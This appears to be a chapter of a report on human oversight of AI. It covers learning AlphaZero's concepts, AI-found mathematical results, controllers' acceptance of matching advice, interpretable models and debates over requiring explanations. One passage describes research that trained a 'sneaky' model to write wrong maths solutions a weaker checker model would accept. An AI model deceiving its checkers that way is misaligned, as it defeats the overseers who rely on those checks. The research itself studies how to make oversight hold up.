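Researchers have found many familiar concepts inside networks, but they have mostly looked for familiar ones, since methods such as TCAV test only for concepts that people choose beforehand. Suppose a network uses 1,000 distinctions, and researchers search for 100 familiar ones and find 90. They have learned a lot about those 90 but almost nothing about the other 910. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that the lack of reported xeno-representations may reflect where researchers have looked more than what models contain.

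Methods that don't start from a chosen concept have a similar bias. Researchers often judge the features a sparse autoencoder finds by whether they can give them sensible labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the method assumes that only a few features are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. The method might miss a concept that doesn't fit these assumptions, or split it into pieces that make no sense separately.

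A familiar label can also hide how a machine's concept differs from the human one. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues warn that this name encourages people to assume the machine's concept is the same as theirs. A new name would remind them that the two probably differ in ways they haven't yet discovered.

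Researchers would learn more by starting with whatever affects the network's behaviour and then asking how much of it people understand. They could, for example, remove all the activity they can't label and measure how much worse the network performs. If it performed much worse, and removing the same amount of activity at random did less harm, their account would be missing something important. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for stable patterns without naming them, altering them to see what changes, and repeating the test on new data. Researchers would try to work out what the patterns mean only after these steps.

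Even this could not prove that a concept is alien, because any number of failed attempts to translate it might only mean that nobody has found the right words yet. A single good translation would show that the concept isn't alien.

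## Can people learn strategies that only machines have found?

People can learn some strategies that only machines have found, if they have time and good examples. Four chess grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's surprising moves after studying similar ones. Professional Go players improved after programs overtook them, and mathematicians have reworked several AI results into forms they can follow. But this learning took from a day to several years, and people can copy a machine's move without knowing when it would be wrong.

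### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

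Like TCAV, their method treats a concept as a direction in the network's activity. But they wanted concepts that nobody had named, so they started from AlphaZero's choices. For each position, they took the line of play that the program preferred and compared it with lines that it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations t moves into a preferred line and a rejected one, the task is to find the vector v that

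minimises ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The condition requires the preferred line to have at least as much of the concept as the rejected line at every step. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, favours a direction that involves few of the network's units. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition, so the search also needs some minimum margin. For something AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

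To find ideas that the program had learned late, the researchers used only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn a concept from examples. This "student" network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. It was trained on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

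The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if activity patterns from AlphaZero's games always reproduced it more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The test is indirect, because a concept could pass if grandmasters knew it but rarely had a chance to use it.

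### The grandmasters' results

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom the researchers thank in their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). All four had won world titles of some kind.

Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

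| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would mean the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. But that standard error seems too small. If eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 extra puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement may well be real, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

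The study also had no control group of players. The researchers compared training on a concept with training on random positions, but only for student networks. We therefore can't tell how much the grandmasters learned about particular concepts and how much they just learned to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think top players are less prone to it because they routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

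In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the defences around Black's king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Several moves later, this weakness allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. Without the weakness, White would have had a losing position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training and two of the four new ones afterwards.

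Nobody explained the concept to the grandmaster, and it isn't clear that anyone could have. The researchers describe it as using an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. They admit that this description may not capture the concept, and that it is not obvious what its examples have in common. If the grandmaster did learn it, they learned it by seeing enough examples, much as people learn to recognise a composer's style.

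Another concept involved giving up a pawn to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles, but in a later one rejected it because of a reply that AlphaZero did not rate as dangerous. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give king safety and winning material more weight than AlphaZero does. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments on the final puzzles but chose another, apparently because they did not trust the idea enough to play it.

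The study therefore gives some evidence that people can learn concepts that a machine found first. It cannot show that people could learn most such concepts, because the first filter removed any that were hard to teach even to another version of AlphaZero. Many of the rejected candidates were probably useless or already familiar, but some may have been concepts too difficult for people to learn.

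### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from many more players. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed over 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. Players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often made moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

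This is hard to explain unless players learned something from the machines, but some of it could be imitation. A player who memorised a program's opening moves would play moves not found in earlier records of human games, and the program used to judge them would rate them highly. The players also had years to study and could check their ideas against a program as often as they liked.

Someone who understands a move can say when it would be a mistake, or find the right move in a position they have never seen. The unseen puzzles in the AlphaZero study tested the second ability, at least roughly, but records of professional games don't separate it from memory. This matters for oversight because an overseer who is used to a machine's strange manoeuvre without understanding it may approve it in a situation where it is dangerous.

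### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for machine concepts. They expect people to need such words for AlphaZero's ideas, just as chess players need "pin" and "fork". A useful word can't be too exact or too vague. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" conveys almost nothing. Once people have a good word, they can combine it with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

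Hewitt and colleagues also propose a way to add such words to a language model. A model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, so developers add a new list for the new word. They then adjust only these numbers, using pairs of answers in which one fits the intended meaning better, until the word steers the model towards answers that fit that meaning. Anyone can then use the word in an ordinary prompt.

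The team made three words as a demonstration. One controls how long the model's answers are, and another makes its answers more varied. Both teach a human idea to a machine. The third can teach a machine's idea to people, because it stands for a good answer by the model's own standards. A user can ask for answers that are good in this sense and examine the results. If they were all long and full of headings, for example, the user would learn something about those standards.

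In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked models to describe in plain language what their new words meant. They tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some descriptions led them to what they call "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to each other to a human reader but make the model behave similarly. A definition that works on the model may therefore not help a person understand the new word.

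Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. They think new words will help most with concepts just beyond what a learner already knows, which is one reason grandmasters were suitable students for AlphaZero. So far, though, their demonstrations involve the familiar ideas of length, variety and quality. The chess study may have taught people unfamiliar concepts without words, but nobody seems to have shown that a new word can do the same.

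### Reworking AI's mathematics

People can confirm that a mathematical result is right without understanding why, and this problem predates AI. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. As a student in 1985, he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult, human-written proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow had none. He really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

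In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns maps whose formulas are polynomials, and a number called the Jacobian determinant that measures how a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, nearby points always go to different places. The conjecture implied that distant points must then go to different places too. The counterexample is

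F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z ).

Its determinant is always −2, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that computer-checked versions appeared on the day of the announcement.

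The formula is easy to check but doesn't show why it works. The determinant of a map this complicated could have about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to vanish. The mathematician Terence Tao called this "a massive miracle" the next day on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Others had already found a geometric explanation, which he rewrote to require less specialised knowledge and leave fewer coincidences unexplained.

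Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors. Any one of these can be the linear polynomial, with the other two making up the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, which is why three points can go to the same place.

He then considers only pairs with no common root, and fixes their scale so that doubling one polynomial and halving the other doesn't count as a new pair. If the polynomials in such a pair change slightly, their roots move only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to the linear one. Nearby points therefore never go to the same place.

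The hard part is to show that a suitable set of these pairs is equivalent to three-dimensional space with complex coordinates, because the conjecture is about maps on that space and the set doesn't look equivalent at first. Tao's account reduces about 1,300 coincidences to this one surprising step. He confirms by calculation that one choice of set works, but writes that he lacks a "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why.

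How much of a result counts as explained depends on what someone wants to know. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen asked why the formula contains its particular combinations of x, y and z. They found that a few simple properties account for these combinations, but they left the coefficients unexplained. Tao's construction produces the coefficients, but only at the end of a long calculation.

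None of this explains how Fable came up with the formula. That hardly matters for the mathematics, since the counterexample would be just as valid if the model had guessed it. It would matter more for a self-driving car, because an engineer can't predict what the car will do on another road just from knowing why swerving was right on one.

### Simpler proofs

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. It asks whether n variables can each be true or false in a way that satisfies a list of conditions, where each condition offers three alternatives. According to the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 0. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a method whose running time is roughly

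2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n).

As n grows, this exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of n.

Within a week of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted an easier proof. Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, appeared that same week, and in it Fortnow recommends that readers start with O'Donnell's. Both proofs aim for simplicity rather than speed, so they are easier to follow than the machine's proof but give a slower method.

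About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes them as saying that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, but that the main ideas were their own. Tao also discussed the Jacobian counterexample with a chatbot and used it to confirm some of his calculations. AI can therefore help people understand what AI has found, and this is relatively safe in mathematics because they can check each step.

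These cases may be unusually favourable, because famous problems attract expert attention. *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026) describes another example, the digestion of the proof of Sendov's conjecture that Tao posted in August. But Fortnow notes that OpenAI released 712 papers on a single day in October, and that people complained about how badly they were written. He hopes that simpler versions of the important ones will follow. There may never be anyone willing to spend a month on many of the others.

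### Learning before the emergency

Tao took about a day to write his account, Mazor and Pass took about a month, and Go players had years. They could take their time because a theorem does not change or hurt anyone while people study it. A driver in a Level 3 car may have ten seconds to take over. To understand a machine's unfamiliar strategies, overseers will usually have to learn them beforehand.

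Training of this kind might help, since experts often recognise a familiar pattern much faster than they could work it out. But the chess study did not test speed, and its participants were expected to spend a long time on each puzzle. Together, the grandmasters missed 39 of AlphaZero's 52 moves before training and 27 of 51 afterwards. If each had been supervising AlphaZero and had vetoed every move they would not have played, they would have vetoed all the moves they missed. These positions were deliberately difficult, but an overseer would also be most tempted to step in when a position is difficult.

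Overseers' knowledge can also go out of date. The researchers compared two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, and in some positions the two selected different moves as best. A driver who has learned how a car merges into traffic may have to learn it again after a software update, and may not know that anything has changed.

An overseer who understands a strategy may still be unable to take it over. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero can defend complicated positions that people would rather avoid, because it can calculate so much more. People can learn its ideas without being able to match its calculation, so they may do better with a slightly worse move that is easier to follow up correctly. Similarly, a driver who understands why an autonomous car has started through a narrow gap may still crash after taking the wheel, if getting through requires the car's reflexes.

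## Should machines be made to act in ways people can follow?

Designers may not need to explain strange strategies if they can restrict a machine to strategies that people recognise. Air traffic controllers seem to accept advice more often when it resembles their own solutions, but the resemblance doesn't make the advice correct. The restriction lowers performance slightly on some tasks and considerably on others. A machine that acts like a person may also choose its actions through a quite different process.

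### Advice that matches the controller

When two aircraft are on course to pass too close, an air traffic controller can often choose between several safe solutions, such as turning either aircraft behind the other or turning both slightly. Controllers have their own habits, and software that always picks the shortest route may suggest something they would never do. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, investigated whether controllers would accept software more readily if it solved conflicts the way they do. Strategic conformance is the degree to which a machine's solution and reasoning match those of the person using it, though the person usually sees only the solution and has to guess the reasoning.

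In a European project called MUFASA, 16 controllers in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in simulated traffic. About two weeks later they saw the same scenarios again, rotated and with new place names, and a supposedly automated system suggested a solution to each conflict. Half of the suggestions were actually replays of the controller's own solutions, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently but safely. The controllers later said they had not recognised their own solutions.

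| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Heavier traffic raised acceptance from 57.0% to 74.6%, almost as much as matching did. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice, so higher acceptance can mean that people are checking less. The experiment couldn't show whether matching helps controllers catch bad advice, because every suggestion was workable and the researchers had told the controllers that each would solve the conflict.

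The controllers also rejected their own solutions a quarter of the time. To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, gave 14 Swedish controllers and trainees the same conflict four times. Ten solved it the same way every time by at least one of four definitions of consistency. But someone who always turned one aircraft behind the other, for example, might vary which aircraft they turned, so an exact replay of one solution may differ from what the controller would do next time. This could explain the rejections in MUFASA, although the follow-up couldn't confirm it.

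The follow-up gave only weak support for matching. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions of both kinds, and some admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with.

### Matching compared with explaining

A later project, MAHALO, asked whether software for controllers should match their habits or explain itself. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, set out four possibilities:

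| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Low conformance | "Stupid AI" does a strange thing, and the user doesn't understand why | "Peculiar AI" does a strange thing, but the user understands why |
| High conformance | "Confusing AI" does the right thing, but the user doesn't understand why | "Perfect AI" does the right thing, and the user understands why |

This scheme treats a familiar solution as "the right thing" and an unfamiliar one as "strange". By that standard, AlphaGo's move 37 would have counted as "stupid AI" because it was unfamiliar to the people watching the match.

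Cocchioni and colleagues give the number of controllers as 35 in one place and 36 in another. The correct number is 34, according to the detailed results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022). The analysis covers 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, because the data from two were faulty.

The controllers received advice based on their own habits, their group's habits, or an optimising program that ignored habits. The display showed the suggested heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or with both the diagram and a written explanation that included how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller tried all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

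Transparency had no main effect on any measure. The type of advice did, but the direction differed between scenarios. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice. In one Italian scenario, they agreed most with the optimised advice and tended to rate it as closer to their own solutions than the "personal" advice was. The personal advice was probably a poor match for the controllers' own solutions. The researchers had too little data to train a model of each controller, so they looked for patterns in six earlier solutions to each conflict, but most controllers had varied their solutions.

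The distance controllers liked to keep between aircraft seemed to matter most. The usual minimum is five nautical miles, but the target in the optimised advice was about seven in Italy and more than ten in Sweden. Westin and colleagues divided the controllers by whether their usual distance was close to the optimised advice or further from it. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, the typical controller in the first group left the distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the second changed it by 2.6 miles.

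Explanations also seemed to make such mismatches easier to see. In the other Italian scenario, when the display showed only a heading, controllers with different habits agreed with the optimised advice more than the others did. Once the explanation stated the distance, they tended to agree with the advice less. These results are only suggestive because they come from many statistical tests on groups of seven or nine people.

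An explanation may still be useful if it lowers acceptance of a system's advice, and Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should aim for understanding rather than agreement. Cocchioni and colleagues go further and conclude that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. But overseers are needed for when the system does the wrong thing, and MAHALO did not measure whether controllers caught dangerous advice.

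A machine that matched its overseer perfectly would never disagree with them, but it would still make errors. If designers made the 99% accurate machine from the earlier example copy its overseer, it would make 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions instead of 100, and the overseer would object to none of them.

The 2015 follow-up accepts that matching will sometimes reproduce human errors. It suggests starting with familiar solutions and introducing better ones as trust grows. This might help controllers learn, much as Go players learned from programs. It could also lead them to trust unfamiliar solutions because the familiar ones worked. Westin warns that matching can raise trust however reliable the system is.

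### Partners that people like

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two programs. SmartBot followed rules a programmer had written. Other-Play had learned by trial and error, with a training method meant to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

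People scored about as well with either program but clearly preferred SmartBot, which they found easier to trust and understand. Experienced players disliked Other-Play the most. One of them scored 70 out of a possible 75 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still strongly preferred SmartBot.

A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), tested eight programs with 241 people and found that people can like learned partners too. People gave some of their highest ratings to learned programs whose training discouraged them from relying on private conventions between partners. They rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally this time, so the strong preference in the first study may have depended on its many experienced players.

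People reacted badly to moves that looked plainly wrong, such as discarding a card when the program's information showed it was playable. When a program that played at random was excluded, each extra percentage point of such discards was associated with a teamwork rating about 9 points lower on a 35-point scale. This is only a correlation across seven programs, and other differences between them may explain some of it.

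Siu and colleagues give AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of a move that looks wrong at first but helps later. They suggest either training machines to avoid such moves or explaining the moves to people beforehand. Training AlphaGo to avoid every move that looked like a mistake would have made it easier to supervise, but would also have ruled out move 37.

### Models simple enough to read

One way to build a machine that people can follow is to make the model itself interpretable. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this often doesn't reduce accuracy, particularly when the data are meaningful entries such as a person's age. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program used in the US justice system to predict whether people will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but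 three rules based on age and number of past crimes are just as accurate.

Rudin adds that a readable model can improve accuracy by exposing faults in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different methods performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data and false assumptions about it, which improved performance significantly.

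The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a leading interpretable model, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). In its simplest form, it learns a separate curve f for each input x and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

A loan officer could look at the curve for income and see exactly how income affects an applicant's score.

Recent tests give mixed support to Rudin's claim. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 40 datasets by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EBM averaged 0.919, and LightGBM, a widely used opaque model, averaged 0.917. But 16 of the datasets were artificial, and the reported averages imply that EBM scored very slightly lower than LightGBM on the other 24. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors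 They Induce* (2026) found a clearer gap in favor of the opaque model, which had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an interpretable one.

The accuracy lost by using models people can follow also seems to be growing as opaque models improve. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) measures how much lower, on average, the best method's error on each dataset is than a given model's, so a smaller gap is better.

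| Model | Gap in June 2025 | Gap in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 14.4% | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| Top-ranked model at the time | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The newer figures come from *TabAbax* (2026). The gap also grows when better competitors appear, so EBM did not necessarily get worse. LightGBM fell even further behind, so much of the gap in 2026 comes from the newest opaque models.

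Designers can recover some accuracy by letting inputs interact, for example so that speed matters more on a wet road. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that a limited number of interactions typically closed about a third of the accuracy gap between simple additive models and an opaque one. Each interaction makes the model harder to read. But *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which defends Rudin's position, accepts that very small models almost always lose accuracy.

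All of these tests involved single predictions from tables of data. A self-driving car has to interpret camera images and choose a long series of actions. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she argues that designers can build in some kinds of interpretability without losing accuracy. The results for tables are weak evidence of how much a readable policy would reduce driving performance.

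### Turning a network into a decision tree

Developers can also train a neural network first and then train a decision tree to copy it, which researchers call policy distillation. If the tree is used only to explain the network, the reasons it shows may be wrong. Replacing the network with the tree avoids this problem because the tree's branches then determine each action.

VIPER, a method that Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, lets the tree play and records the situations it reaches. The network then gives the action it would have taken in each one, and the developers fit a new tree to these examples. Repeating the process teaches the tree to recover from its own mistakes. Situations in which a wrong action would be costly get more weight:

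w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

Here V(s) is the expected future score if the network acts in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected score if it takes action a first. The weight is therefore the loss from the worst possible action. In driving, it would be high just before a junction and low on an empty straight road.

The trees performed as well as the networks in versions of the video game Pong and in the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Bastani and colleagues could also prove things about the trees, for example that one would never lose a simplified version of Pong. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into small programs for a wider range of tasks. They found that making a policy more interpretable did not necessarily reduce its performance, but no single type of program best balanced the two on every task.

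These successes depended partly on what the trees received as inputs. In Pong, the tree got the positions of the ball and paddles as numbers, so it didn't have to find them in an image. A decision tree for driving would probably need a separate network to detect pedestrians, and that network could still be opaque. A tree can also be too large to follow, since one with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 endings. And if a strategy has no short description, as may be true of perfect play in chess endgames, no small tree can reproduce it exactly.

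### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A third approach lets a machine find an answer by any method, but trains it to present a solution that a less capable checker can follow. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school maths problems. They trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct, and rewarded a larger model for correct solutions that the small model accepted. They also trained the larger model to play a "sneaky" role, in which it wrote wrong solutions that the small model would accept. Over several rounds of this training, the small model had to learn to spot increasingly convincing errors.

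People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky ones. When the researchers instead rewarded the larger model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. But training for checkable solutions improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone.

To limit this drawback, developers could let one model solve the problem freely and have another rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solution might not describe how the first model found the answer, but in maths that wouldn't matter if every step was valid. This approach is harder to apply to driving, where a written argument can't prove that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement. The training also needs problems with known answers, which are easier to find in school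 maths than in open-ended work.

### Familiar behaviour with unfamiliar reasons

People tend to assume that a machine reasons as they do if it reaches the same solution. Westin counts this as a benefit because it saves operators the effort of working out what the machine is doing, but he acknowledges that a solution can't reveal the reasoning behind it. MUFASA shows how easily people could be misled, since its suggestions were recordings that no program had worked out.

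A car that responds only to brake lights would seem to drive like a careful person until it met a vehicle whose brake lights had failed. A car that drove strangely from the start might keep its overseer alert. Making a system's behaviour look human is therefore a weaker safeguard than using an interpretable model, whose decision process people can read.

Even a readable process is worthwhile only if overseers use it well enough to make up for the lost performance. Suppose an opaque machine makes 100 errors, and its overseer corrects 10 but introduces 5 by overriding correct actions, leaving 95. If a readable machine makes 125 errors on the same task, its overseer must correct at least 31 more errors than they introduce to leave fewer than 95. None of the experiments with controllers or Hanabi players measured whether oversight made up for lost performance.

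The restriction makes the most sense where several solutions are about equally good, as when a controller can safely turn either of two aircraft. Where performance matters more, Cocchioni and colleagues recommend looking for the best solution and adjusting it to the controller's preferences where possible. When the system departs from those preferences, it should be able to explain why its solution is better.

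## Is explanation a realistic safety requirement?

Requiring every autonomous system to explain every action would exclude many useful machines without reliably exposing their errors. But the usual substitutes, such as testing and automatic monitors, can miss errors too. It seems more realistic to require evidence that a system is safe for a particular use, and to require an explanation when nothing else can provide that evidence or when someone is owed a reason.

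### Treatments that nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should judge AI systems by their tested accuracy, not by whether anyone can explain them. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Choosing an explainable program over a more accurate opaque one means more wrong diagnoses. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote him in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023) as calling a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the errors.

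London also warns that a plausible explanation can keep a bad treatment in use. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that a more accurate diagnosis doesn't necessarily make anyone healthier, because doctors may ignore a program they don't understand or misuse its output. London could accept much of this, since he also wants trials that measure patients' health. Such a trial could show that an opaque program helps patients, just as trials showed that aspirin does.

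There is good evidence that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the results people get with it. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites a study of 181 professional recruiters who assessed job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time.

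It is unclear whether explanations would fix this. Buijsman accepts that common kinds of explanation have done little to improve people's decisions, but he expects better ones to help. Besides the maze experiments, he cites a study in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. He concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results overall, nobody can object to it on the basis of its results.

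A readable model can reveal a danger that accuracy figures don't show. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. These patients did better because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used this prediction to decide who could safely go home, some of them might have died. The researchers could see and correct the pattern in a readable model, but they might have missed others like it in a neural network.

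London answers that the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which was the question the data could answer. In his view, the hospital's mistake would be to use the model for a different decision without testing it for that purpose. That seems right, but someone first has to notice that the prediction and the decision concern different questions, and the readable model made this easier to notice.

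### Other routes to the same goals

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that when people want explanations as a means to another goal, there may be better ways to reach it. For example, an auditor can check whether a lending program discriminates by comparing its decisions for different groups, without knowing how it made them. A good track record may also justify relying on a program's output, as it does for a thermometer.

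Buijsman thinks appeals are different. A rejected applicant may accept every fact in their file and still believe that the program weighed those facts badly. They can't argue against reasoning that nobody can state. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* doubts that automated systems can give the explanations people want here, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes instead. That would suit a regulator who sees thousands of cases, but it offers much less to a single applicant, because a system with excellent overall outcomes may still have treated that person wrongly.

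Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He would demand an explanation from his daughter if she hit her brother, but not if she suddenly started to dance. One of his examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins would judge it on accuracy alone, because in his view the worst it can do is miss a case that the operator might have missed anyway. This underestimates the risk, because an operator who has come to trust the program may take the lack of an alert as a sign that there is no cardiac arrest.

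Robbins argues that an explanation helps an overseer only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. But in that case, he says, programmers could write those considerations into ordinary software and wouldn't need machine learning. He concludes that opaque systems should not make decisions that require reasons, such as refusing a loan.

The dilemma has some force for loans, where people can list the relevant facts, but little for driving. Everyone knows that a pedestrian in the road is a good reason to brake, but no programmer can write rules that reliably identify one from millions of pixels. An overseer may also know that some considerations, such as an applicant's race, are unacceptable without being able to list all the acceptable ones.

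### Holding machines to a human standard

Zerilli and colleagues, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and invent reasons afterwards, so it may be a double standard to demand more transparency of a machine. Peters (2024) makes a similar point about science in *Living with Uncertainty*. Researchers who classify images by eye can't guarantee that irrelevant features didn't influence them, but it can still be rational to trust their classifications.

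Buijsman replies that other people can still assess the reasons someone gives, even if those reasons are incomplete. If a surgeon justifies an operation by citing a scan, a colleague can look at the scan. This is an argument for giving reasons that others can check, but not necessarily for giving faithful explanations. A machine could meet the same standard by pointing to evidence, whatever process produced its decision.

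A better reason to treat machines differently is that their failures may follow no familiar pattern. People have long experience of how other people fail, and can often tell when a driver is drunk or a colleague can't handle a task. Another reason is that a fault in a car's software is in every car that runs it, whereas one person's blind spot affects only that person's work. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's software mistaking the full moon for an amber traffic light, which could have happened in any car with that software.

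### Handlers instead of explanations

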